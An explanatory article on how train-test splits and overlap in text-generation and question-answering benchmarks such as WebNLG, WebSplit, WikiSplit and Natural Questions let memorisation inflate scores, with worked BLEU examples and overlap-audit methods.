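# Splitting Datasets to Measure Generalisation in Text Generation, and How Memorisation Passes for Capability

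## What a held-out score is meant to show

Text generation is the part of natural language processing in which a program writes text, such as a translation, a summary, a headline or a sentence stating what a database record contains. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are shared datasets that pair inputs with texts people wrote for them. A program that learns from examples could score perfectly on those same examples by storing them, so the benchmark's creator holds some back for scoring. A good score on the held-out inputs should show generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs that the training data do not already answer. But if the held-out inputs share facts, names or wording with the training data, a model can do well by memorisation, which means recalling stored material instead of working out the output from the input.

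A dataset is usually split into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the development set to choose between versions of the model, deciding how long to train and which settings to keep. They then use the test set, ideally once, to score the final version. A researcher who tries ten versions on the test set and reports the best has made it a second development set, and part of the best version's lead will be luck. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review 257 papers in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and list overfitting through repeated use of the same sets among the field's recurring complaints about splits.

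### What a random split estimates

The simplest way to make the three sets is to shuffle the data and cut. The justification is statistical. Suppose that every item, in training and test alike, comes independently from one distribution $D$. For a model $f$ and a scoring function $s$, the average over $n$ test items,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(f(x_i), y_i),$$

then estimates the score $f$ would get on a fresh item from $D$, and the estimate tightens as $n$ grows. Nothing in the argument concerns items from anywhere else. Shuffling also spreads the quirks of a dataset evenly over all three sets. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) makes the point that spurious correlations in the training set will generally hold in the test set too, so a model that has latched onto one gets credit for it.

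A held-out score can overestimate how well a model will do on new data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random-split scores on seven language tasks with scores on new samples that any user would expect the model to handle, such as news from another agency or tweets from the following day. The random-split scores were better on all seven tasks. In one task, a classifier built on the language model BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than a guessing baseline on a random split, but only 45% fewer on new books. In headline generation, the one task where the model wrote text, the improvement over copying the input sentence fell from 0.095 to 0.069 when the test headlines came from a later year than the training headlines.

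The random split and the new sample also ranked systems differently, which matters more than a uniform inflation would, since people mostly use these scores to rank systems. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their part-of-speech tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on the random split but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their random-split scores would have picked the one that did worse on the new sample.

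Those experiments concern the "one distribution" half of the assumption. The other half, independence, is hard to satisfy in text generation.

### Two facts, one sentence

Data-to-text generation means writing text that states the content of structured data. The WebNLG benchmark, which Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, describe, takes its data from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each input is a set of one to seven triples. A triple is one fact written as subject, relation, object, and two of WebNLG's concern the American astronaut Alan Shepard:

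- (Alan Shepard, birthPlace, New Hampshire)
- (Alan Shepard, occupation, test pilot)

A reference is a human-written text for an input. For these two triples, it might be "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire and served as a test pilot." If a model writes "Alan Shepard was a test pilot born in New Hampshire," the output is correct because it states both facts and adds none. To produce it, the model had to combine two facts in one sentence, name Shepard only once and express two relation labels in English.

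Nobody wants to read thousands of these, so a program does the scoring, most often with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, devised for machine translation. BLEU counts the word sequences that an output shares with its references. For each length $n$ from one to four words, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference. (A repeated sequence counts no more often than it does in any single reference, so writing "the the the" earns little.) The score is

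$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where the brevity penalty BP equals 1 for an output at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ for a shorter one, with $c$ words against the reference's $r$. The program pools the counts over the whole test set first, but a single sentence is enough to show the metric's habits. Count the full stop as a word. The correct output above matches 11 of 11 single words, 7 of 10 pairs, 4 of 9 three-word sequences and 1 of 8 four-word sequences, and it loses some more for being short. BLEU: 34. Now take the reference and change "New Hampshire" to "New York". That sentence is false, and it scores 78.

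Extra references reduce this problem, and WebNLG has several for many of its inputs. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) also found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and English speakers' judgements of Chinese-to-English translations, though they tested only five "systems", two of which were human translators. However, Dhar and colleagues cite several later papers that found weak correspondence between automatic metrics and human ratings, and others showing that surface overlap misses differences of meaning. Metrics that match the reference's own words are a further concern for the study of memorisation, because they give their best scores to a model that can reproduce those words from memory.

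### Why generation datasets overlap

The way people build these datasets often gives such a model the opportunity. Writing text costs money, while facts are easy to recombine, so the same facts tend to appear in many inputs. A version of WebNLG on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, has fourteen single-triple entries with Alan Shepard as the subject. Fourteen facts allow 9,907 different sets of one to seven facts. WebNLG contains far fewer about Shepard because its creators selected combinations that would make a coherent text, but its inputs still outnumber the entities in them. The Astronaut category had 663 distinct inputs built from 74 entities (including places, missions and dates as well as astronauts), and the Monument category had 333 inputs and 47 entities.

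Two of the seven-triple inputs in the Hugging Face copy differ in only one triple, which gives Shepard's date of birth in one input and his occupation in the other. Both inputs are in the training set. If a shuffle had put one of them in the test set, no complete input would have appeared twice, but the training data would still have contained English text expressing six of the test item's seven facts together. The seventh fact has its own single-triple entry.

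Gardent and colleagues first paid crowdworkers to write a sentence for each single triple, then asked them to merge those sentences into a natural text for the larger inputs. This was a sensible precaution against misreadings of the data, but it also means that phrases from short texts reappear in long ones along with the facts, occasionally with their errors. One reference for Shepard's occupation contains "Test pilot", with a capital T, and the same stray capital appears in a reference for seven triples.

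Multiple references create another way for test inputs to appear in training. The version of WebNLG that Gardent and colleagues used for their 2017 competition paired 25,298 texts with 9,674 inputs, or about 2.6 texts each. Shuffling the pairs instead of the inputs before splitting scatters the texts for one input across all three sets. If 80% of the pairs go to training and a test pair's input has two other texts, the chance that at least one of them is in training is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. The mistake is easy to make because the Hugging Face copy stores each training text on its own row, with the input repeated.

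Other datasets have the same problem, and WebNLG's creators were themselves trying to improve on something more repetitive. RNNLG, an earlier dataset, was made by enumerating combinations of attributes and values in four small hand-written catalogues of televisions, laptops, restaurants and hotels. With the values removed, its 22,225 inputs reduce to 2,155 patterns, or about ten inputs per pattern, compared with 2.4 in WebNLG. Gardent and colleagues remarked that this repetition makes learning easier and makes it harder to tell how well a system would handle unseen input. *Split and Rephrase* (Narayan, Gardent and colleagues, 2017) took recombination much further, rearranging WebNLG's own facts and texts into WebSplit, a benchmark of over a million pairs built from 5,546 distinct complex sentences. Models could score well on it by reciting facts.

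A random split of such data therefore estimates the score on another recombination of the same small stock of material, which may not be what the evaluation was meant to measure.

### Three things that go by the name of memorisation

The crudest form of memorisation is verbatim recall, where the model reproduces all or a long stretch of a training text word for word. It is also the easiest to catch, since a program can search the training data for the output.

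Recall of entity-fact pairs is harder to see. An entity-fact pair is an entity together with a fact about it, such as Shepard and New Hampshire. A model that has met the two together in input after input can learn to write "New Hampshire" whenever "Alan Shepard" appears, without consulting the triple that says so. The sentence around the fact may be entirely new, so a search for copied text finds nothing. And as long as the input does list the birthplace, the output is correct and the score is high. The habit comes to light when the input leaves the birthplace out and the model states it regardless, or when the input is about somebody the model has never met. (A model pretrained on the web may well have picked up the pair before it ever saw the benchmark, DBpedia being drawn from Wikipedia.)

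A model also has to store vocabulary and grammar. It must have learned that English expresses the relation "occupation" with phrases like "worked as" or "served as", and that a person whose nationality is "United States" is an American. No sensible benchmark penalises this, because the training set is meant to teach it.

The line between facts and vocabulary is blurry. WebNLG gives the astronaut Alan Bean's education as "UT Austin, B.S. 1955", and one of the references expands this to a Bachelor of Science degree at the University of Texas at Austin. Spelling out "B.S." seems like vocabulary, but spelling out "UT Austin" is closer to supplying a fact about a university that the input never states. A model that has stored this fact will match that reference better than one that hasn't. A rough way to sort such cases is by how widely the stored item applies. The expansion of "B.S." helps with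 anyone who has that degree, the expansion of "UT Austin" helps with graduates of one university, and the link from Shepard to New Hampshire helps only with Shepard.

### What the model has not seen

Every held-out input is new in some way, and the benchmark's creator has to choose which way before deciding how to shuffle the data or what percentages to split it into. In data-to-text generation, an input can be new in at least five ways.

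| What is new | A test input might contain | The training set may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of facts | Shepard's birthplace together with his occupation | Each of the two facts, alone or in other company |
| A fact | (Alan Shepard, deathPlace, California) | Shepard, California, and other people's places of death |
| An entity | Any fact about Buzz Aldrin | The same relations, with other astronauts as subjects |
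| A relation | (Apollo 12, backup pilot, Alfred Worden) | Apollo 12 and Worden, but no backup pilots |
| A topic | Facts about an athlete or a politician | Astronauts, airports, universities |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A hotel chain that wants descriptions of the same two hundred hotels, with different details for different guests, needs a model that can handle new combinations of details, and a model that has memorised the hotels is no worse for this purpose. A newspaper that wants short biographies of newly elected politicians needs one that can handle new entities. Shuffling WebNLG's inputs mainly tests the first row of the table, so a dataset creator who cares about another row has to build a split for it.

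The rows also tend to occur together, as the competition mentioned above shows. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes a test set in two roughly equal halves, one from ten categories that the training data covered and one from five that it did not. In the first half, all 188 relations, 342 of the 343 subjects and 1,011 of the 1,033 objects had already occurred in the training or development set. In the second half, only 51 of 159 relations, 6 of 238 subjects and 57 of 898 objects had. These figures count the parts of triples, so they don't show how many whole triples were new.

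The neural system from the ADAPT Centre in Ireland had the best BLEU score of the nine systems on familiar categories, 60.6, but came seventh on unfamiliar ones with 10.5. UPF-FORGe, a rule-based system from Barcelona, rose from eighth place to first, although its own score fell from 40.9 to 35.7. The Barcelona team had written templates by hand for every relation in the training and evaluation data, including those that were new to the learned systems, so its rise in rank is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning. The topic, the entities and most of the relations all changed at once, so the two scores are not enough to determine which changes caused ADAPT's fifty-point drop.

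## A benchmark solved by reciting facts

ADAPT's fifty-point drop did not show what its system had been relying on. For WebSplit, a benchmark that Narayan and colleagues built by recombining WebNLG's texts, two other researchers traced a high score to memorised facts about particular entities.

In WebSplit's task, split-and-rephrase, a model has to rewrite one long sentence as several short ones that together state exactly the same facts. To make the examples, Narayan and colleagues took each single-sentence WebNLG text, divided its triples into smaller groups in every possible way, and joined existing WebNLG texts for those groups. One of the long sentences covers the politician who leads Birmingham, an architect born there and a building the architect designed. Its rephrasings include a text for the first triple followed by a text for the other two.

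A group of triples often has several texts, so the number of possible rephrasings multiplies. Seven facts with five one-sentence texts each would give $5^7 = 78{,}125$ rephrasings, even without counting those that combine facts in a sentence. The maximum for any sentence in WebSplit is 76,283, but the median is 16.

Narayan and colleagues divided the distinct complex sentences, which are the inputs, into 4,438 for training and 554 each for development and test. This is an input-disjoint split, meaning that no complete input occurs in more than one set, though parts of inputs may. The short sentences in the outputs were not kept apart, so the same one could appear in more than one set.

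Their own paper contains a sign of the problem. One input stated that Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire and served as Chief of the Astronaut Office. A plain model, given only the sentence without its triples, wrote that Shepard was a test pilot born in New Hampshire on 18 November 1923. It omitted his job as Chief and added two facts that were not in the input. Narayan and colleagues called these additions hallucinated. But because this model scored only 48.92 BLEU, while the systems that also received the triples and divided them up before writing reached 78.77, they concluded that the ability to split was the key to the task.

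### Alan Shepard, three times over

Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase: Better Evaluation and a Stronger Baseline*, first trained the plain model again, with one layer instead of three. The model is an encoder-decoder, in which one neural network turns the input words into vectors and another produces the output one word at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism gives the input words weights that sum to one and determine how much each word contributes to the choice of the next output word. The one-layer version scored 77.48 BLEU, almost as much as the best system with access to the triples.

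A gain of more than 28 points from a smaller network is odd. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that dropout may explain it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder to memorise examples exactly. Narayan and colleagues had set the dropout rate at 0.8, while Aharoni and Goldberg used 0.3. If this explanation is right, a good part of the gain came from letting the model memorise more.

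The outputs had three recurring faults: unsupported facts, repeated facts and missing facts. The unsupported facts all seemed to concern entities named in the input. Aharoni and Goldberg then plotted the attention weights for a sentence about the novel *A Wizard of Mars*. Throughout the output, most of the weight stayed on the first word of the title, and very little went to "hardcover", the author's first name or the ISBN. One would expect this pattern from a model that looks up the book and ignores the rest of the sentence, although attention is weak evidence on its own because the vector for one word can carry information about its neighbours.

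They also searched the training set for the model's output and found 1,645 of its 1,693 sentences (97.16%) there word for word. This was possible because 99.09% of the simple sentences in the test set were also in the training set, or 89.8% if each distinct sentence counts once. (The test set had 393,420 simple sentences but only 4,015 distinct ones, so the common ones dominate the first figure.) A model could therefore do well on this benchmark by reciting training sentences. But a model that split every test sentence properly, in the references' own words, would have scored about 99% on the same count, so we can't tell from the search whether this model was reciting without reading the input.

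Aharoni and Goldberg made up two inputs that come much closer to showing that the model had learned entity-fact pairs. One was just the name "Alan Shepard" three times in a row. The model's output stated that Alan Shepard is dead and that he was a test pilot. Both facts are true, and neither could have come from the input. "AFC Ajax" three times in a row produced a sentence about the owner of the club's training ground and another that named its manager as "Jong Ajax", which is actually the reserve team, so the model's recall was imperfect. Both outputs were still fluent statements about the right entity, like the unsupported facts in the model's ordinary outputs. Strange outputs would have meant little, because the inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

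### No fact in two sets

Aharoni and Goldberg then divided the complex sentences again, at random but subject to two rules:

- Every relation must appear in the training set. It may appear in the other sets too.
- No triple may appear in more than one set.

With a triple-disjoint split, a model can still learn from the training set how English expresses a birthplace or an author, but it has to determine who was born where from the test sentence.

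The proportions stayed close to 80/10/10, with 4,506 distinct complex sentences for training, 535 for development and 503 for test. Only one of the 41,734 simple sentences in the new test set also occurred in training. All 37 test relations appeared in training, as the first rule requires, but only 25 of the 120 test entities did, and the training set's coverage of the test vocabulary fell from 96.35% to 61.67%. The new split therefore removed most of the familiar names as well as the familiar facts, and a fall in score could come from either loss.

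Unfamiliar names are a particular problem for a plain encoder-decoder, which chooses each word from a fixed list and cannot write a name that is missing from it. Aharoni and Goldberg therefore added a copy mechanism, a component that other researchers had already used for summarisation. It lets the model take an output word directly from the input. The probability of writing the word $w$ next becomes

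$$p(w) = p(z{=}1)\,p_{\text{copy}}(w) + p(z{=}0)\,p_{\text{softmax}}(w).$$

Here $p_{\text{softmax}}$ is the usual distribution over the fixed vocabulary, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ is a distribution over the words of the input, given by the model's attention weights. The switch $z$ determines which distribution is used. At each step, the model computes $p(z{=}1)$, the probability of copying, from the decoder state, the previous output word and the attention-weighted summary of the input.

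Suppose the input mentions Lumezzane, an Italian football club whose name is not in the vocabulary. Then $p_{\text{softmax}}$ is zero for that name, and a model that cannot copy can never write it. If the copying model gives copying a probability of 0.8 and puts 0.7 of its attention on the name, it writes the name with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

The models came in three sizes, by the number of units in the network. Their BLEU scores on the two test sets were:

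| System | Original split | New split |
|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 55.67 | 55.66 |
| Plain, 128 units | 76.56 | 5.55 |
| Plain, 256 units | 77.48 | 5.28 |
| Plain, 512 units | 75.92 | 6.68 |
| With copying, 128 units | 78.55 | 16.71 |
| With copying, 256 units | 83.73 | 23.78 |
| With copying, 512 units | 87.45 | 24.97 |

Copying helped on both splits. The largest copying model set a new record on the original split, nearly nine points above the best system that had used the triples, but its score was more than 62 points lower on the new split.

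While this work was in press, Narayan and colleagues released a larger version of the benchmark, WebSplit v1.0. It also keeps training and test triples separate, but doesn't guarantee that every test relation appears in training. The largest copying model scored 25.47 on it, which Aharoni and Goldberg took to mean that more data alone would not solve the task.

They also read the outputs for 20 complex sentences from each development set and marked every short sentence in them. On the original split, 46 of the 51 sentences from the largest copying model were correct. The largest plain model got 36 of 49 right, with 12 unsupported, and the middle-sized one got 42 of 46 right. These figures might have satisfied someone who checked only for correct sentences. On the new split, none of the three plain models produced a correct sentence. The largest copying model got 11 of 54 right, with 36 unsupported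 and 43 facts missing, and on v1.0 it got 3 of 44 right.

In one failure, the input sentence said that Madeleine L'Engle, who was influenced by George MacDonald, wrote *A Severed Wasp*. The model credited the novel to MacDonald and added that it came from the United States. Copying gave the model the right names to choose from, but it still had not learned to work out from the sentence who did what.

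### What doing nothing scores

The first row of the table is the strangest. Returning the input unchanged fails completely at splitting, yet it scored about 55.7 BLEU on both data splits. That is at least 30 points higher than every model on the new split, and also higher than the plain model in the original paper.

The score is high because a good split reuses most of the original's words, often in the same order, and BLEU counts only shared word sequences. A score of 50 on this task therefore does not mean half success. Narayan and colleagues had warned about this and also reported the number and length of the output sentences.

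The unchanged input is useful as a control, however. It involves no memorisation, so its score depends only on how closely the references follow the inputs. This hardly differed between the two test sets, so the collapse cannot be due to references that stray further from their inputs. A model that merely failed to split the sentence would have scored in the fifties. These models scored between 5 and 25 because their output was about something other than the input sentence.

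Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, measured how inaccurate BLEU is when sentences are split well. They had four people split Wikipedia sentences by hand, then scored the results against existing references that simplified the wording without splitting sentences. With eight references per sentence, the human splits scored 73.03 and the unchanged originals 94.63. Human judges rated the two much closer for preserving meaning, giving the splits 4.70 out of 5 and the originals 5.00.

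To check whether the references were to blame, Sulem and colleagues also scored six splitting systems using the hand-made splits as references. BLEU's rank correlation with human ratings of simplicity was −0.70. Six systems is a very small sample, but there was no sign that better references had fixed the problem. *MinWikiSplit* (2019), which introduced another corpus of split sentences, reports no BLEU scores for this reason.

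### A million edits

Aharoni and Goldberg were right that more data of the same kind did not help. Botha, Faruqui and colleagues (2018) tried a different kind in *Learning To Split and Rephrase From Wikipedia Edit History*. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, and editors often break up long sentences, so Botha and colleagues compared neighbouring versions to find a sentence in one that had become two in the other. The first new sentence had to begin with the original's first three words, the second had to end with its last three, and both had to share enough wording with the original.

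The resulting dataset, WikiSplit, has a million examples. Its training set contains 989,944 distinct complex sentences and a vocabulary of 633,000 words, compared with 16,938 sentences and 7,000 words in WebSplit v1.0.

Botha and colleagues then trained the largest copying model's architecture on the new data and tested it on WebSplit v1.0. They also had people judge the short sentences that each version wrote for 50 development inputs.

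| Training data | BLEU on the v1.0 test set | Short sentences marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (input returned unchanged) | 58.7 | – |
| WebSplit v1.0 (the earlier model) | 30.5 | 22% |
| WikiSplit | 60.4 | 91% |
| WikiSplit and a sample of WebSplit | 62.4 | 95% |

(The earlier model has 30.5 here and 25.47 above because Botha and colleagues pooled the word counts over the whole test set, while Aharoni and Goldberg averaged the scores of single sentences.)

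The architecture was therefore capable of the task. When trained on a small set of repeatedly recombined facts, it memorised them. A million sentences from across Wikipedia are much harder to memorise, so copying from the input was presumably easier to learn. WebNLG also derives from Wikipedia, so WikiSplit may well mention some of the same people and places. But a model that recited facts about them would have produced unsupported sentences, and the WikiSplit model produced 8 of those in a sample where the earlier model produced 82.

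The table is also the clearest evidence against the metric. The WikiSplit model got nine in ten sentences right but scored only 1.7 points higher than a baseline that leaves the input unchanged.

Going the other way, a model that had learned from WebSplit alone scored 4.2 on WikiSplit's development set, where unchanged inputs scored 73.4. Given a sentence about an opera that Handel composed in Hamburg in 1708, it wrote that "Handel is the capital of 1708". It described a short, greyish monster as a food. (Food is one of WebNLG's categories.)

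WikiSplit is also flawed, because Wikipedia's editors were not trying to preserve meaning when they split sentences. Botha and colleagues found an unsupported or missing statement in 32 of 100 sampled examples, and recommended training on WikiSplit but evaluating on WebSplit. *WikiSplit++* (Tsukagoshi, Hirao and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to check whether each complex sentence in the corpus implied its short ones, and discarded 36.6% of the examples. In one faulty pair, a pink creature that can produce bubbles from its mouth becomes a blue one that produces staples.

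On one hand-made test set, a model trained on the cleaned data wrote fewer unsupported sentences than one trained on the original (2.0% against 4.5%, as judged by the same kind of classifier), while its BLEU score changed by 0.1 points. Cleaning the data did not bring a similar improvement on a test set of legal contracts. Researchers still use WikiSplit for evaluation, and *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* (2025) includes it among the benchmarks for two of Meta's Llama models. If a reference mentions staples and the source does not, a faithful output loses points for leaving them out.

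### Three rules

Even with the facts kept apart, WebSplit's grammar was predictable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Small but Mighty*, took 100 complex sentences from its test set and found that all of them fit one of three grammatical patterns: a relative clause ("which was created by..."), a conjunction, or a participle ("Serving the city of..."). They wrote a program with one rule for each pattern. It replaces the relative pronoun with the noun it refers to, splits the sentence at "and", or removes the modifying phrase and puts the subject in front of it.

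The program scored 61.3 BLEU, against 56.0 for the copying model trained on WikiSplit. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 outputs of each by hand, each was correct 64% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the rules, since they rely on ready-made grammatical analysers that are themselves trained neural networks. Still, the program needed no training on split sentences, and the result means that even when triples are kept apart, a system can do as well on WebSplit as a good neural model of 2018 without being able to handle much of English grammar.

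Better neural models did outperform rules. In *Fact-aware Sentence Split and Rephrase with Permutation Invariant Training*, Guo, Ge and Wei (2020) trained a model on WikiSplit and then on WebSplit. It scored 71.0 BLEU on v1.0, compared with 59.7 for DisSim, an older and larger set of hand-written rules. Human raters also rated it higher for preserving meaning, 4.40 against 3.65. But the best model that Guo and colleagues trained on WebSplit alone scored only 37.3 BLEU, far below the 57.2 they measured for unchanged inputs.

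Zhang and colleagues then built two test sets with more varied grammar, one from Wikipedia and one from legal contracts, and paid crowdworkers to write the references and rate the outputs. To count as correct, an output needed full marks for sense and grammar, no added or missing facts, and splits in all the right places and no others. On the Wikipedia set, 37.3% of the ratings for the neural model met this standard, compared with 28.5% for the rule-based system and 68.4% for human rewrites. But the neural model had the highest BLEU score, at 87.0, while the human rewrites scored 77.8.

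By then, the neural model's main faults were clumsy grammar and sentences it should have split further, rather than recitation. The raters found added facts in 0.3% of their judgements of the model on this set, compared with 6.3% for the human rewrites.

### The task since then

The models that recited facts about Alan Shepard were small recurrent networks that had learned all their English from WebSplit. Current models can already write before they are given the task, and researchers often just ask them to split sentences. In an early attempt, Tsukagoshi and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, three worked examples and tested it on three hand-made test sets, including the two from Zhang and colleagues. On all three, its BLEU score was lower than that of the unchanged input. But on the Wikipedia set from Zhang and colleagues, the classifier labelled 98.5% of its outputs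 as supported by the original sentence, and GPT-3 returned the input unchanged only 1.5% of the time. The low BLEU score is therefore weak evidence about whether it could split sentences.

The most recent figures come from a closely related task, in which a model breaks a sentence into separate claims for fact-checking. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) prompted four models with 1,000 sentences from the cleaned version of WikiSplit. Three of them, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not near the frontier in 2026. Without any repair step, these three kept between 99.7% and 100% of the names, dates and numbers in the input, and between 2.6% and 6.6% of the claims they wrote still needed splitting. By the standards of 2018, the task looks easy for them. But the first measure only counts what a model leaves out, so adding that Alan Shepard was a test pilot would not have lowered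 a model's score.

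## Counting what the training and test sets share

The search that found 99% of WebSplit's simple test sentences (89.8% of the distinct ones) in its training set was an overlap audit. Anyone who has both sets can run one. The auditor chooses a unit to compare, normalises the text so that trivial differences don't hide a match, counts the test items that share a unit with the training set, and scores those items separately from the rest.

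### Choosing what to count

The unit can be a whole input, an output sentence, a triple, an entity or an answer. For summarisation, it can be the wording of the reference summaries, which Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, compared between training and test sets. Let $u(x)$ be the set of such units in a test item $x$, and let $U_{\text{train}}$ contain every unit of that kind in the training set. The overlap rate of a test set $T$ is then

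$$\text{overlap}_u(T) = \frac{\left|\{x \in T : u(x) \cap U_{\text{train}} \neq \emptyset\}\right|}{|T|}.$$

This formula counts a test item as overlapping if it shares at least one unit with the training set. Suppose a test input gives Alan Shepard's birthplace and occupation, and the training set has only the birthplace. The input overlaps under this formula, but not under a rule that requires every triple to occur in training. The two rules can give very different rates for inputs of seven triples, so an audit has to state which one it used.

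The choice of unit can matter even more. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a dataset in which each item consists of two sentences and a condition specifying the respect in which to compare them. Only two complete items, or 0.042% of the test set, also occur in training, so the dataset would look clean to somebody who checked only for repeated items. But 27.08% of the test sentences and 40.75% of the conditions also occur in training.

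Normalisation is usually light. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, lowercased answers, removed punctuation and articles, and standardised spacing before comparing them. Heavier normalisation finds more matches, some of them debatable. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), which audits training data for mathematical reasoning, combines five checks, including one that ignores digits. That check can catch a problem that recurs with new numbers, although a model that has seen the old version still has to redo the arithmetic.

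The last decision is whether $T$ keeps its repeats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, audited collections of human ratings that researchers use to train and test programs for scoring image captions. The training set of one collection, Spica, contains 68.4% of the ratings in the test set of another, Polaris, but only 32% of the test set's image-caption pairs. The figures differ because the shared pairs are the ones that several people rated. Both are worth reporting. Researchers compute the benchmark's score over ratings, so the first figure better indicates how much of a published score is open to memorisation, while the second is better for judging how much of the test material is also in the training set.

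### Scoring the slices

Suppose that 600 of a test set's 1,000 items overlap with training, and that two models score as follows.

| | 600 overlapping items | 400 other items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 65 | 50 | 59 |

Model A's overall score is $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 30 = 60$, and Model B's is $0.6 \times 65 + 0.4 \times 50 = 59$. A leads the table, yet B is 20 points better on new inputs. If the overlap rate were $\rho$, A would score $30 + 50\rho$ and B would score $50 + 15\rho$, so A leads only when more than 57% of the items overlap. A slightly different shuffle of the data could have reversed the ranking without any change to either model. (BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so its slice scores don't average to the overall score in quite this way, but a program can still compute it for each slice.)

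Lewis and colleagues did this for three datasets of factual questions with short answers: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, both from search engines, and TriviaQA, from trivia websites. All three had random splits, and none contained an exact duplicate of a question, so counting repeated inputs would have found no overlap.

A program searched for answer overlap, where an accepted answer to a test question is also an answer in the training set. It found overlap for 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. TriviaQA's figure is higher partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 forms of each answer, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so each question has more chances to match.

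Question overlap means that the training set contains a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. Lewis and colleagues didn't trust a program to judge this, so three expert annotators compared 1,000 questions from each test set with up to 50 training questions each that had similar answers. They found a paraphrase for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 overlapping pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. In one pair, both questions ask who played Pink in *The Wall*, but one mentions Pink Floyd and the other mentions that it is a movie.

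The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that several systems answered correctly, by slice.

| System | All | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Answer new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

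FiD, RAG and DPR search Wikipedia before they answer, while T5-11B and BART are pretrained language models that answer without looking anything up. The system in the last row finds the training question most similar to the test question and copies its answer.

T5-11B did best on repeated questions but worse than all three searching systems on the others. Repeated questions make up about a third of the test set, so roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points came from them. The copying system beat BART by 0.2 points overall, even though BART did better on both kinds of new question. This is a small, real example of the comparison between Models A and B.

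These slices differ in how common their answers are, as well as in overlap. Countries, small numbers and famous people are the answers to many questions, so they tend to appear in the training set, and the answers that don't appear there tend to be rarer. Some of FiD's fall from 71.3 to 34.5 could come from rare answers being harder to find on Wikipedia rather than from memorisation.

### Three counts of the same questions

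ELI5 is a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and users' paragraph-length answers. Its creators tried to avoid putting similar questions in different sets by comparing the questions' words, giving more weight to rare ones. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) checked how well this had worked. For each of 300 questions from the validation (development) set, they found the seven closest training questions using embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar content lie close together. Three crowdworkers then marked each pair as approximately the same question, a different question on a similar topic, or unrelated.

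Of the 300 questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic. Agreement between the crowdworkers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though Krishna and colleagues also checked the labels themselves. A neural network trained to recognise paraphrases found one for only 46% of the questions, because it often missed paraphrases with very different wording.

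Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, repeated the exercise with 104 questions and arrived at 23.1%. They used a stricter definition, under which two questions with different assumptions are not paraphrases. This distinction mattered to them because they were studying questions that rest on false assumptions. For example, one validation question asks how the body copes with transfused red blood cells that carry different DNA from the patient's own. A similar training question asks how a transfusion changes the DNA from blood, but doesn't assume that red blood cells carry any.

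Still, the definition can't explain the whole difference. Another 31.7% of their questions had a training neighbour with a similar intention, which brings the total to only 54.8%. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021), which compared the questions' embeddings without human judges, also confirmed the overlap but found much less than 81%. ELI5 clearly has repeated questions, but any single percentage depends heavily on who judged the pairs and what they were told to look for.

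Krishna and colleagues' system, which then led ELI5's public leaderboard, scored about the same on questions with a paraphrase in training as on the rest, although one would expect it to do much better on the repeated ones. Its ROUGE-L scores were 24.3 and 24.8 respectively. ROUGE-L rewards an output for the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Only 53 questions in this comparison had no paraphrase, but splitting the whole validation set with the paraphrase recogniser also gave close scores, 24.6 and 24.2.

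That is weak evidence that the system ignored the repeated material, because ROUGE-L barely separates good answers from bad ones on this task and would hide even a large difference between slices. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0. The longest human answer scored 21.2, lower than the system's 24.4 across the validation set, although people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's only 14%.

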